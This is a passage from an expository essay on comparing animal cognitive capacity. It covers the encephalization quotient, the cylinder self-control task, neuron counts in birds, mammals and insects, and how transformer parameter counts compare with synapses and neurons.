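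Jerison's formula predicts a brain of 13.6 g for a mammal with the raven's body mass and 152 g for one with the chimpanzee's. The raven's EQ is therefore 14.5/13.6, or 1.1, and the chimpanzee's is 368.4/152, or 2.4. By this measure, the raven's brain is about average for a mammal of its size.

*Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* fitted a line to 2,062 bird species, with a slope of 0.594 and an intercept of −1.08. If the logarithms are to base 10 and the masses are in grams, which gives realistic brains for ordinary birds, the expected brain mass is

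$$0.083\,x^{0.594}$$

This predicts only 5.6 g for the raven, so its EQ rises to 2.6.

| Reference group | Raven | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals, Jerison's formula | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Birds, fitted line | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Each animal's own class | 2.6 | 2.4 |

When each animal is compared with its own class, the raven has a slightly higher encephalization quotient (EQ) than the chimpanzee. This difference depends on the body mass used for the chimpanzee, since one weighing 40 kg would match the raven's EQ of 2.6. When both animals are compared with birds, or both with mammals, the chimpanzee's EQ is much higher.

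When two animals share a formula, *a* cancels out and their order depends only on *b*. The chimpanzee here has 25.4 times the raven's brain mass and 37.5 times its body mass, so the ratio of their quotients is

$$\frac{\mathrm{EQ}_{\text{chimpanzee}}}{\mathrm{EQ}_{\text{raven}}} = \frac{25.4}{37.5^{\,b}}$$

Whether the chimpanzee or the raven scores higher depends on the choice of *b*. With *b* at 0, there is no correction for body mass, and the chimpanzee scores 25 times higher than the raven. With *b* at 2/3, it scores 2.3 times higher. The two tie when *b* is about 0.89, and with *b* at 1, which is the plain ratio of brain mass to body mass, the raven scores about 50% higher.

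Even "birds" may be too broad a reference group. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* found that both the slope and the intercept of the line relating brain size to body size differ between groups of birds. Crows and their relatives have some of the largest brains for their body size of any birds, so a raven would look less exceptional among them.

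Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, argues that the encephalization quotient (EQ) is invalid because no single formula can give a mammal's expected brain mass if the exponent relating brain mass to body mass differs between groups of mammals. When Willemet fitted one line to monkeys, apes and insect-eating mammals together, the monkeys and apes with the largest brains fell below the line and the insect-eaters with the smallest brains fell above it.

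Venditti and colleagues instead attribute the varying exponents to a curve in the relation between brain and body mass. In data from 1,504 mammal species, they found that brain mass rises less steeply with body mass among large mammals, even on logarithmic scales. One curve fitted the data better than a separate straight line for each order. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) extended the analysis to 4,679 species, including birds, fish and insects, and again found that one curve fitted almost all groups.

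The choice between a straight line and a curve matters most for very large animals. For a sperm whale, the line predicts a brain of about 12 kg and the curve predicts about 7 kg. The actual brain weighs about 7.8 kg, which is about two-thirds of the first prediction and slightly more than the second. Baker and colleagues suggest that some apparent correlations between relative brain size and other traits may result from fitting a straight line instead of a curve.

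### What predicts test scores in primates

Among primates, brain measures corrected for body mass seem to predict behaviour less well than uncorrected ones, which weakens the case for the correction. Deaner and colleagues (2007), in *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability across non-human primates*, compared how well eight measures of brain size predicted general cognitive ability. They took their measure of ability from their earlier work, which had found that some primate species consistently outperform others across a broad range of tasks. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, the sizes of the whole brain and the neocortex, the mammalian brain's layered outer sheet, were both good predictors, but the measures that corrected for body size were not.

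Deaner thought that some correction for body size was probably necessary, since men have larger brains than women on average without a consistent difference in IQ, and elephants and whales have larger brains than humans. But he thought that completely controlling for body size was "almost certainly a mistake". If large animals tend to be cleverer, perhaps because they live longer and have more time to benefit from flexible behaviour, a full correction removes some of the difference the researcher is looking for.

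van Schaik, Triki and colleagues (2021), in *A Farewell to the Encephalization Quotient*, tried to find the right amount of correction. They wanted the slope of a line joining animals with the same body plan and the same cognitive ability but different body sizes. To estimate it, they compared males and females in primate species where the sexes differ greatly in size. The slope was about 0.27, as van Schaik and colleagues report, and the resulting measure fitted the results of cognitive studies better than EQ. With this slope, an animal with twice the body mass needs 21% more brain to do equally well. With Jerison's exponent it would need 59% more. The method does assume that males and females of these species have equal ability.

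Fully correcting for body size also leaves little difference between species. *Whatever you want* reports that body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size between primates, so small errors in brain or body mass could change a species' position after the correction.

But absolute brain size does not predict every result among primates either. The German Primate Center tested lemurs, which have small brains for primates, and they scored almost as well as monkeys and great apes, according to the German science news service idw. The center concluded that the relationship between brain size and cognitive ability cannot be generalized.

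### The cylinder task

MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, tested how well brain size predicts performance on a much larger scale, with 567 animals of 36 species. In their cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the middle of an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube. The animal passes a trial if it still goes to an open end, and fails if it bumps into the wall while reaching straight for the food.

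In the other task, known as A-not-B, the animal repeatedly finds food under container A and then watches the experimenter move the food to container B. Searching under A is an error. Across all the species, absolute brain volume best predicted success. Relative brain size had no significant effect overall. It did predict success among primates, but less strongly than absolute size did.

The sample, which included 23 primates but only seven birds, limits how far this result extends. Kabadayi and colleagues also note that each animal had just one trial of the A-not-B task. A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, found that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance on that task. It also notes that in MacLean and colleagues' own analysis, brain size correlated significantly with the scores of monkeys and apes but not with those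 of other mammals.

Kabadayi and colleagues repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, giving each bird ten trials. The table compares their results with some of the 2014 results.

| Species | Trials passed | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 cm³ |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 cm³ |
| Orangutan | 99.1% | 377.4 cm³ |
| Jackdaw | 97.0% | 5.2 cm³ |
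| Capuchin monkey | 95.9% | 66.6 cm³ |
| Bonobo | 95.0% | 341.3 cm³ |
| Coyote | 95.0% | 85.2 cm³ |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 cm³ |
| New Caledonian crow | 92.0% | 7.3 cm³ |
| Rhesus macaque | 80.0% | 89.0 cm³ |
| Domestic dog | 79.1% | 87.0 cm³ |
| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 cm³ |

The ravens matched the chimpanzees although their brains are about 25 times smaller, and the jackdaws did slightly better than the bonobos and gorillas although their brains are 66 and 94 times smaller, respectively. The exact order at the top means little, because ravens and chimpanzees both got the highest possible score, so a harder test might separate them, and the jackdaws' lead over the gorillas was about one trial in 40. But if brain volume determined performance across birds and mammals, birds with such small brains should have done far worse.

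Brain size still predicted success within the birds when Kabadayi and colleagues combined their three species with the seven from 2014. Absolute volume and the residual were both significant predictors, and absolute volume fit better. This differs from the usual view of birds. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands*, for instance, says that the ability to come up with new behaviour depends on relative rather than absolute brain size. The best measure may therefore depend on the behaviour as well as the group.

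Some of the correlation among birds may also come from differences in experience. Zebra finches, two sparrow species and orange-winged amazons (a parrot species) all improved over their ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning about transparent surfaces. The crows, ravens and jackdaws had experience with such surfaces from a young age and did not improve in this way. A finch that doesn't know what clear plastic is may fail the task even if it can control itself. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* raises this doubt and notes that parrots do well in tests where they have to wait for a better reward.

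### Holding back a reach is not planning

The cylinder task measures whether an animal can hold back a reach. MacLean and colleagues called this self-control, but Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, disputed that their results show anything about how self-control evolved. Kabadayi and colleagues agree with Beran that the tasks test something more basic, because the animal doesn't choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. They call this more basic ability motor self-regulation.

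Planning probably depends on this ability. A raven that could not stop itself from grabbing the nearest food would never save a stone for later. But an animal can pass the cylinder task without planning, because its training with the opaque tube has already rewarded it for going to the ends. If the learned value of that action outweighs the urge to reach for the visible food, the animal will go to an end without working out what either movement would lead to. An animal that does plan may still fail if it doesn't realize that the plastic will stop it.

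Neither study tested whether inhibition scores follow planning capacity, so the correlation that MacLean and colleagues found does not show that larger brains plan better. The ravens' perfect score is a counterexample to absolute brain size as a measure of inhibition across birds and mammals, but it does not show that small brains plan well.

### When the body changes instead of the brain

Relative brain size can also change while the brain stays the same. Suppose a species colonizes an island with little food, and over many generations its body mass halves while its brain mass stays constant. Jerison's formula then predicts a brain 37% smaller than before, so the species' EQ rises by 59%, although it may plan no better than its ancestors did.

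Conversely, when bodies grow, relative brain size can fall even though brains get larger. *Neuronal and non-neuronal scaling across brain regions within an intercross of domestic and wild chickens* found a slope of only 0.253 between brain and body mass among individual birds. If breeders doubled the body mass of a flock and its brains followed this slope, the brains would grow by 19%. The line for bird species predicts 51%, so the chickens' relative brain size would fall by about a fifth.

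Relative brain size can mislead a study of the pressures that favour planning, because it also changes when body size changes. If dense forest favours small bodies because they move through branches more easily, and brains shrink less than bodies, forest species will have large brains for their size. A researcher who correlates habitat with relative brain size may then conclude that forests favour intelligence. *Controlling for body size leads to inferential biases in the biological sciences* reports that most of the brain studies it reviewed concluded that ecological conditions had selected for relative brain size, without considering selection on body size as an alternative.

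Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that brain size has lagged behind body size in the evolution of carnivores, but none in primates. Venditti and colleagues think that apparent lags come from fitting straight lines to a curved relation. They also reject the idea that primates have large brains for their body size mainly because their bodies shrank. Brain mass increased along more than 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, and body mass along fewer than 65%. In whales and dolphins, by contrast, *Co-evolution of cerebral and cerebellar expansion in cetaceans* suggests that changes in body mass may account for most of the variation in relative brain size. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct the changes in brain and body mass separately before attributing a high residual to selection on the brain.

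### Close relatives and distant ones

Brain mass is easiest to defend as a measure among closely related species. Their brains have similar parts in similar proportions, so a larger one is more likely to have extra capacity of the same kind. Their bodies and senses are also similar, so they are easier to test fairly. In *Bird brains*, Chappell (2016) concludes from the cylinder results that absolute brain size helps to explain differences within a taxonomic group but not between groups.

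Breeding experiments give the most direct evidence that brain size itself affects behaviour. Logan and colleagues describe two lines of guppies, one bred for large brains and the other for small, that differed by about 15% in relative brain size. The lines performed differently in some learning tasks, but almost all of the links between brain size and behaviour depended on the test or the sex of the fish. So even within one species, a larger brain did not bring a general improvement.

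Brain size can also fail to predict performance among closely related species. In the cylinder task, coyotes passed 95% of trials, while grey wolves, whose brains are about 50% larger, passed 77%. The wolves may have had less experience of transparent barriers, or brain volume may be a poor guide to inhibition in these animals. Logan and colleagues recommend studying closely related species that behave differently, and measuring the brain regions involved in the behaviour rather than the whole brain.

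The parts of the brain have evolved in different proportions in distantly related groups, and total brain mass does not show these differences. Willemet found that monkeys and apes had, on average, about twice as much neocortex as carnivores with the same size medulla, a part of the brainstem that controls functions such as breathing. A better formula for expected brain mass would not remove this difference, because two animals can have the same brain mass and body mass but different proportions of each brain part. The same mass of brain tissue can also contain very different numbers of neurons, which are packed much more densely in birds than in mammals.

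## Neuron counts in mammals, birds and insects

Some biologists count the neurons in a brain, the cells that process signals, instead of weighing it. If each neuron does about the same amount of processing in every species, neuron counts should reflect an animal's capacity to plan better than brain mass does. Most of this research focuses on the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, because flexible behaviour seems to depend on it more than on the rest of the brain. The pallium includes the mammalian cortex and its counterpart in birds.

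### Turning a brain into a liquid

The older counting method, stereology, is to slice a brain thinly, count the neurons inside small frames on some of the slices, and scale up. This goes wrong if the frames miss the crowded parts or the sparse ones. The isotropic fractionator, which Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, avoids the problem by turning the tissue into an evenly mixed liquid. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used it on the right half of a whale's brain. They cut the cortex into 148 blocks and treated each one as follows:

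1. They weighed the block and ground it up in a detergent solution, which breaks cells open and sets their nuclei free.
2. They added a dye that binds to DNA and glows under a fluorescence microscope, which makes every nucleus visible.
3. They shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly and counted them in four tiny samples, with 60 to 300 nuclei in each.
4. They multiplied the average number of nuclei per millilitre by the total volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells.
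5. They treated another sample with an antibody that attaches to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei to find the proportion that were neurons.

The number of neurons in a block is therefore

$$N = \frac{n}{v}\,V f$$

where *n* is the average number of nuclei per sample, *v* is the volume of a sample, *V* is the volume of all the liquid and *f* is the proportion of nuclei that belong to neurons. Suppose that a block makes 20 millilitres of liquid, that the samples of 0.0001 millilitres contain 150 nuclei on average, and that 40% of the nuclei are neurons. The liquid then has 1.5 million nuclei per millilitre and 30 million in total, and 12 million of them come from neurons.

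Chance affects both counts. Four samples of 150 nuclei give a total of 600, and a count of that size typically varies by about 4%. Checking 500 nuclei for the antibody adds an error of 5% or 6%. The combined error is about 7% for the block, but most of it averages out over 148 blocks.

Averaging does not remove errors that go in the same direction in every block. If the antibody fails to mark some neurons, for example, every count will be too low. Birds pose an extra difficulty because their red blood cells, unlike those of mammals, have nuclei. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, recognized these nuclei by their long oval shape and left them out. They also had to cut the brain along borders that were sometimes hard to see, so a few neurons may have been counted in the wrong region. At least three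 groups have checked the method and found it at least as accurate as stereology. But because the method grinds up the brain, it cannot measure how the neurons were connected.

### Birds, primates and a whale

*Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) reports neuron counts for 28 bird species, obtained with the isotropic fractionator. Parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots and corvids (the crow family) also had a larger share of their neurons in the pallium.

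*Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* used the same data to compare the pallium with the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for its role in movement. For every 100 neurons in the cerebellum, parrots have about 160 in the pallium, songbirds 98, other birds 70 and mammals 26.

The table combines counts from several studies.

| Species | Brain mass | Pallial neurons | Pallial neurons per gram of brain |
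|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14.5 g | 1.2 billion | 83 million |
| Macaw | About 20 g | 1.9 billion | About 95 million |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion | 18 million |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7.4 billion | 13–16 million |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | 11 million |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 1.2 million |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion | 1.3 million |

The macaw's count is an inference from *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017), which reports that pigeons have 17 times fewer pallial neurons than ravens and 27 times fewer than macaws. The monkey's brain is more than four times as heavy as the macaw's but has slightly fewer pallial neurons. A chimpanzee's brain is 25 to 30 times as heavy as a raven's, depending on the dataset, but has only five or six times as many pallial neurons. The ravens' success in the cylinder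 task is therefore less surprising given their neuron count than given their brain weight. Chappell suggests that flight favoured light brains with small, closely packed neurons, and that the short distances between them may speed up processing.

Neuron density varies because brains grow in different ways. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues describe the mass of the cortex as a power of its neuron count, with an exponent of about 1.09 in primates and 1.58 in other mammals. With ten times as many cortical neurons, a primate has about 12 times as much cortex, while another mammal has about 38 times as much because its neurons are also larger and farther apart. In songbirds and parrots the exponent is close to 1, so their brains stay small as they gain neurons.

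Neuron counts can also depend heavily on the method. In 2007 Eriksen and Pakkenberg used stereology to estimate that minke whales have 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times the new figure and not far below the human count. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the earlier study sampled too little tissue. It used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues estimate that its average counting frame contained less than one neuron.

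However, choosing the wrong regions would not fully explain the gap. The densest block in the new study had 4,510 neurons per milligram of grey matter, the tissue where most cortical neurons lie. If the whole cortex were that dense, it would contain about 5 billion neurons, far short of 12.8 billion.

Two other findings support the lower figure. The old and new studies roughly agree on the number of non-neuronal cells, so the new method probably wasn't losing cells in general. The relation between cortical mass and neuron count in non-primate mammals also predicts 3.4 billion neurons for a cortex of this mass, although that relation was derived with the same counting method and would share any error that affects all large brains. The new count comes from a single whale, but individuals of a species usually differ by 20% to 50%, which is too little to explain a fourfold difference.

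### Which neurons to include

A ranking by neuron number depends on which part of the brain researchers count. The minke whale's whole brain has 57.5 billion neurons, but 94% of them are in the cerebellum. The African elephant's has more than 250 billion, about three times the human total, but with 45 in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have suggested that the elephant's extra neurons help control its trunk and have little to do with cognition. This is plausible, but it requires a judgement about what the neurons do, which can't be made by counting them.

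Ströckens and colleagues counted neurons in two crow species, rooks, pigeons, chickens and ostriches, using four birds of each species. Ostriches have the largest brains of any living bird but are not known for remarkable cognitive skills. In one hemisphere, the ostriches' pallium weighed about 7.5 g and had 200 million neurons. The corvids' pallium weighed about 2 g and had over 300 million, although of the corvids, only rooks had a statistically clear difference in neuron count from ostriches.

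The difference was larger in the mesopallium and nidopallium, where the corvids had twice as many neurons as the ostriches. These two associative areas lie between the areas that handle sensation and those that handle movement. Ströckens and colleagues take this as support for the idea that complex cognition depends specifically on associative neurons. Pigeons and chickens had far fewer pallial neurons than corvids, so they fit both this idea and the simpler one that the total number matters. Only the ostrich comparison distinguishes the two ideas. Ostriches aren't known for being clever, but that is weaker evidence than a failed test would be.

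### Innovation in 99 bird species

Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, know of only one study that relates measured neuron counts to cognition and also accounts for shared ancestry. Daniel Sol and colleagues published it in 2022, with counts for 111 bird species from 24 families. They measured cognition with a database of more than 4,400 reports of wild birds eating new foods or using new feeding techniques, published in 204 ornithology journals between 1960 and 2020. They left owls out of the analysis of these reports because people rarely see what nocturnal birds do, and 99 species remained.

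A raw count of reports would favour common, well-studied birds. Sol and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of papers about each species, the size of its range, whether it lives in towns or on islands, and how much it migrates.

After these adjustments, species with more pallial neurons still innovated more, including when Sol and colleagues accounted for body mass. The number of neurons in the brainstem, which controls more basic functions, predicted innovation less well. Pallial neuron number increased with absolute and relative brain size, which could explain why each measure has predicted performance in some studies of birds.

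By contrast, innovation was more common in species with lower neuron density. Small bird brains tend to have the highest densities, but they have so little tissue that they still contain few neurons in total. High density therefore seems useful only in a brain large enough to hold many neurons.

The database of reported innovations can include behavior that requires no planning. A bird that tries an unfamiliar berry may just be hungry or bold, and one that gets into a new kind of food container may have pulled at it until it opened. Neither has to work out the consequences of several actions. Sol and colleagues also found that birds with many pallial neurons tend to develop for longer after hatching. The extra time to learn before independence could make them more inventive, apart from any direct effect of their neurons.

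### Pigeons that learn slowly

A pigeon has about 70 million pallial neurons, compared with 1.7 billion in a rhesus monkey. If the number of these neurons determined what an animal could do, pigeons should do far worse than corvids and monkeys. Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues compared primates, corvids and pigeons in five areas where researchers had tested them in very similar ways.

In three of these areas, pigeons did as well as monkeys. After learning to put pictures of one to four objects in ascending order, both could order pictures with more objects, such as seven and nine. Both could also learn to tell four-letter English words from nonsense strings and then classify words they had never seen. In a test of short-term memory for coloured squares, trained pigeons did slightly better than monkeys, and carrion crows did equally well.

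Pigeons did worse in the other two areas. Trained pigeons could peck at a mark on their bodies that they could see only in a mirror, but there was no report that they went on to use mirrors for themselves, as trained monkeys did. In tests of whether an animal understands that hidden objects still exist, ring doves, close relatives of pigeons, could find a hidden object but, unlike corvids and great apes, could not follow it through a series of moves.

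Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues conclude that neuron number is a poor predictor of the level an animal can eventually reach. They think it may better predict how quickly the animal learns and how easily it applies a rule to new situations. Pigeons needed many more trials than monkeys to learn the number task, and they need more examples than corvids to learn an abstract rule.

This conclusion matters for planning tests, although none of the five areas was planning. In Lind's associative model of the spoon test, a bird that learns faster would need fewer trials to give the stone a high value. Neuron counts could therefore correlate with success at saving tools across species even if none of the animals planned.

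### Four features instead of one number

Neuron number may matter only in combination with other features of the brain. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, note that corvids and parrots match great apes in reviews of many cognitive tests, although a chimpanzee has about six times as many pallial neurons as a raven or a kea, a New Zealand parrot. They propose four features that birds and mammals evolved separately and that complex cognition may require:

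| Feature | What it might contribute |
|---|---|
| Many associative neurons in the pallium | Combining information between sensation and movement |
| An area like the mammalian prefrontal cortex | Representing rules, categories and whatever is relevant to the current task |
| A dense supply of dopamine to associative areas | Signalling which actions succeeded |
| Flexible working memory | Holding information while the animal uses it |

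The prefrontal cortex is at the front of the mammalian brain. Its counterpart in birds, the nidopallium caudolaterale, is near the back of the forebrain. In both areas, individual neurons can be active while an animal remembers something it no longer sees. More recent recordings from monkeys and crows show that this activity comes in short bursts within each trial and looks continuous only when researchers average over many trials.

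Working memory has the clearest connection with planning. An animal comparing two paths has to remember where the first leads while it works out the second. Associative neurons might help explain why ravens perform about as well as apes, since corvids have roughly as many of them as chimpanzees have neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose admit that this comparison is not entirely fair, because chimpanzees also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex.

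Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose call their list of four features speculative. It also explains what birds and mammals share better than it explains the differences between birds. Pigeons have a nidopallium caudolaterale with a dense dopamine supply, and their working memory compares well with that of monkeys. Of the four features, the number of associative neurons most clearly separates pigeons from corvids. The other three may be necessary for complex cognition, but they are not enough to bring a pigeon up to a raven's level. Güntürkün and his colleagues suggest comparing the wiring of related species with high and low abilities, which might reveal a difference other than neuron number or the features on their list.

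### The dispute over neuron counts

Herculano-Houzel has argued for years that the absolute number of pallial neurons is the best anatomical guide to a species' cognitive abilities. The whale study, which she co-authored, describes this number as the strongest known correlate of those abilities across vertebrates and uses it to place minke whales between monkeys and great apes. In 2023 she applied the idea to dinosaurs, estimating neuron numbers from the space inside their skulls and proposing that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared important cognitive features with monkeys and apes.

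Caspar and several of his current co-authors rejected that proposal. Jensen and colleagues then criticized their article and defended neuron counts as the best available brain-based proxy in living birds and mammals, while agreeing that nobody can estimate them reliably for dinosaurs. In their December 2025 reply, Caspar and colleagues accept that neuron counts correlate with some cognitive abilities but consider the correlation too noisy to infer behaviour from. They add that none of the 16 studies Jensen and colleagues cited for a close link analysed neuron counts directly, and that most used relative brain size or other anatomical measures.

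Caspar and colleagues also show that neuron counts, like brain size, tend to increase with body size. Body mass explains about 80% of the variation in the number of forebrain neurons among mammals, and about 90% among primates alone. It explains 60% among birds in general and 88% among parrots and songbirds. Even humans and ravens have roughly the number expected for their body mass within their own groups. They infer that some of these neurons probably serve the demands of a larger body.

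The correlation between neuron count and body mass may arise partly because larger bodies need more neurons to control them, and partly because large animals may gain more from flexible behaviour over their longer lives. When species with more neurons do better on a planning test, researchers still have to check whether body size, lifespan or time spent learning could explain the result.

Neurons may also differ in what each one can do. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that a minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter, less branched dendrites (the extensions that receive signals) than a giraffe's, and fewer of the tiny spines where many signals arrive. The whale's neurons also contain a protein involved in producing heat. They acknowledge that a whale and a monkey with the same number of neurons could therefore differ greatly in processing capacity.

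Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, think it is a mistake to look for a single quantity called intelligence in all animals and a single quantity in the brain that measures it. They compare this to arguing about whether engine size or the number of cylinders better describes how an engine works. Both may correlate with acceleration, but neither explains the design, and both become less informative when the comparison includes aircraft as well as cars.

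Barton and Barrett also doubt that anyone can separate the brain's "cognitive" neurons from those that serve the senses and movement. In primates, visual signals reach much of the cortex, including areas researchers often describe as associative. Some visual areas also take part in working memory and processing numbers.

They consider behaviour just as hard to divide up. Human infants who fail the A-not-B task by searching where the object was hidden before can pass, with the same number of neurons, if an experimenter attaches weights to their arms or stands them up.

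Planning is narrower than intelligence, and researchers can ask whether an octopus or a crow plans without ranking them on a common scale. But Barton and Barrett's objections still apply to any test of planning, because the animal has to see the problem and move its body to show what it has worked out.

One hypothesis does link neurons directly to planning. Mathias Osvath and colleagues propose that warm-blooded animals, which need a lot of food, evolved larger brains and denser neurons that let them explore by simulating more possibilities. Under this "endothermic brain hypothesis", as Caspar and colleagues describe it, model-based exploration is the main cognitive difference between warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals. Caspar and colleagues consider the idea sound in principle but find little support for it in fossils. Several lines of evidence suggest early relatives of *Tyrannosaurus*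 were already warm-blooded, but some of their descendants still had small, simple brains about 150 million years later. Some cold-blooded fish also have high neuron densities.

### More neurons within one species

Comparing individuals of one species avoids many of these difficulties. If extra neurons improve cognition, individuals with more of them should tend to do better.

The results conflict. Caspar and colleagues cite evidence for such an effect in guppies bred for larger or smaller brains, but also a study of laboratory mice that found no effect. The mice varied considerably in neuron number, since Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report that numbers within one genetically varied strain differ from the average by around 50%. In humans, indirect measures of neuron number suggest a moderate effect that differs markedly between the sexes.

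Breeding guppies for brain size may also have changed other traits, such as how their neurons connect or how boldly they approach a new task. The mice may have varied so much in mood or motivation that a modest effect of neuron number went undetected. Neither result shows whether adding neurons to an otherwise unchanged brain would improve planning.

### What a million neurons can do

A honeybee has about a million neurons in its whole brain, roughly a thousandth of the number in a raven's pallium. Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009) that brains this small can perform many feats that people associate with much larger ones. Models of neural circuits suggest that telling small numbers apart or sorting objects into categories may take very few neurons.

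Chittka and Niven therefore asked what large brains are for. Part of their answer is that large bodies need larger neurons. Large brains also repeat similar circuits many times, which allows finer perception, more storage and more parallel processing. They thought these advantages were unlikely to produce wholly new kinds of behaviour, and that how circuits connect may matter more.

Barron and Mourmourakis (2024), in *The relationship between cognition and brain size or neuron number*, write that the correlation between neuron number and a cognitive ability weakens as researchers include a greater variety of animals. For example, suppose that bees with more neurons learn a task faster than other bees, and that the same is true among parrots. If most bees can learn the task about as well as most parrots, the thousandfold difference in neuron number between the two groups will predict almost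 nothing. Caspar and colleagues criticize this study for reconstructing many of its neuron counts with problematic methods. But the measured counts for pigeons and monkeys show a similar mismatch. The monkey has about 24 times as many pallial neurons, yet the two animals reach equal final performance on several tasks.

Insects can perform some tasks with few neurons, but neuron count may still limit planning in more demanding tasks. Nobody has shown that bees or jumping spiders look ahead by more than one decision.

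An animal that chooses between two paths at each of three successive forks has eight possible routes, and with ten forks it has 1,024. If it simulated these routes one at a time, remembering only the current route and the best one so far, each additional fork would double the time it needed but add little to its memory load. With more neurons, it might simulate several routes at once or store a larger and more accurate map. The number of neurons could therefore limit how far ahead an animal plans, or how quickly, without affecting a choice between two walkways.

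To test this, researchers would need animals with similar circuits but different numbers of neurons, and a task where they could add forks until the animals failed. The guppy lines nearly meet the first condition, but the learning tasks used with them do not measure how many steps ahead a fish can look.

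## Parameter count and what it corresponds to in a brain

Counting parameters is much easier than counting neurons, because a network's parameters are numbers in a file. It is harder to decide which feature of a brain to compare the count with, and whether two networks with the same count have the same capacity to plan.

### Counting the parameters of a small network

A neural network consists of simple units. A basic unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, then adds up the results and one more number called a bias. If the total is positive, the unit outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero. A unit whose output favours turning left at the fork might have a weight of 3 for "food on the left", a weight of −2 for "wall on the left" and a bias of 0. With only a wall on the left, the total is −2 and the unit outputs 0. The two weights and the bias are this unit's three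 parameters, and training adjusts all of them.

Most language models are transformers, which divide their input into tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or one cell of a maze. The transformer represents each token as a list of *d* numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The attention step normally uses four tables of *d* × *d* weights. The feed-forward step uses one table to expand the list to 4*d* numbers and another to shrink it back. If we ignore biases and a few other small items, the count for a width of 512 is:

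| Part | Weights | With *d* = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4*d*² | 1,048,576 |
| Feed-forward step | 8*d*² | 2,097,152 |
| One layer | 12*d*² | 3,145,728 |
| Two layers | 24*d*² | 6,291,456 |
| Eight layers | 96*d*² | 25,165,824 |

*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) lists two real networks of this width, one with two layers and 7 million parameters and the other with eight layers and 27 million. The formula comes close to both counts, and small differences in layer design can account for the remaining gaps.

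A network that processes text also needs an embedding table, which holds a starting list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 512, this table has 25.6 million parameters, slightly more than all eight layers combined.

### Is a parameter like a synapse?

People usually compare a parameter to a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. Both determine how strongly one part of the system affects another, and both change with learning.

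One weight can do the work of many synapses, because a transformer applies the same weights to every token. In a maze of 30 × 30 cells, a two-layer network uses the same 6.3 million weights to process all 900 cells. A synapse stays in one place, so an animal would need something like 900 copies of a circuit to do the same processing at 900 points in its field of view.

In some ways a synapse does more than a weight, which only multiplies its input by a number. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) describes the NMDA receptor, which is found at many synapses. Its effect depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses and on its position in the cell, and its current lasts long enough to combine signals that arrive tens of milliseconds apart.

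Parameter counts also grow differently from unit counts. Doubling the width of a transformer from 512 to 1,024 gives each layer four times as many weights. So if one network is "four times as large" as another by parameters, it may be only twice as large by units. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) makes this an explicit design choice, in networks whose artificial neurons can be simple or elaborate. The total number of parameters is

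$$P = N(k_e + k_c)$$

where *N* is the number of neurons, *k_e* is the number of parameters for the internal workings of each one, and *k_c* is the number for its connections. A million parameters could make 1,000 neurons with 1,000 parameters each, or 100,000 neurons with 10 each.

### Is a unit like a neuron?

Beniaguev and colleagues tested how many artificial units it takes to imitate one biological neuron. They began with a simple textbook model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden unit predicted the model's firing almost perfectly.

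They then used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, with long branching dendrites. They sent random signals to its synapses and trained networks to predict whether the cell would fire in each millisecond. They needed seven layers of 128 channels each for a good fit, or 896 units if each channel counts as one. Given a millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, this network gave the first a higher score 99% of the time. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one layer of 128 units did about as well.

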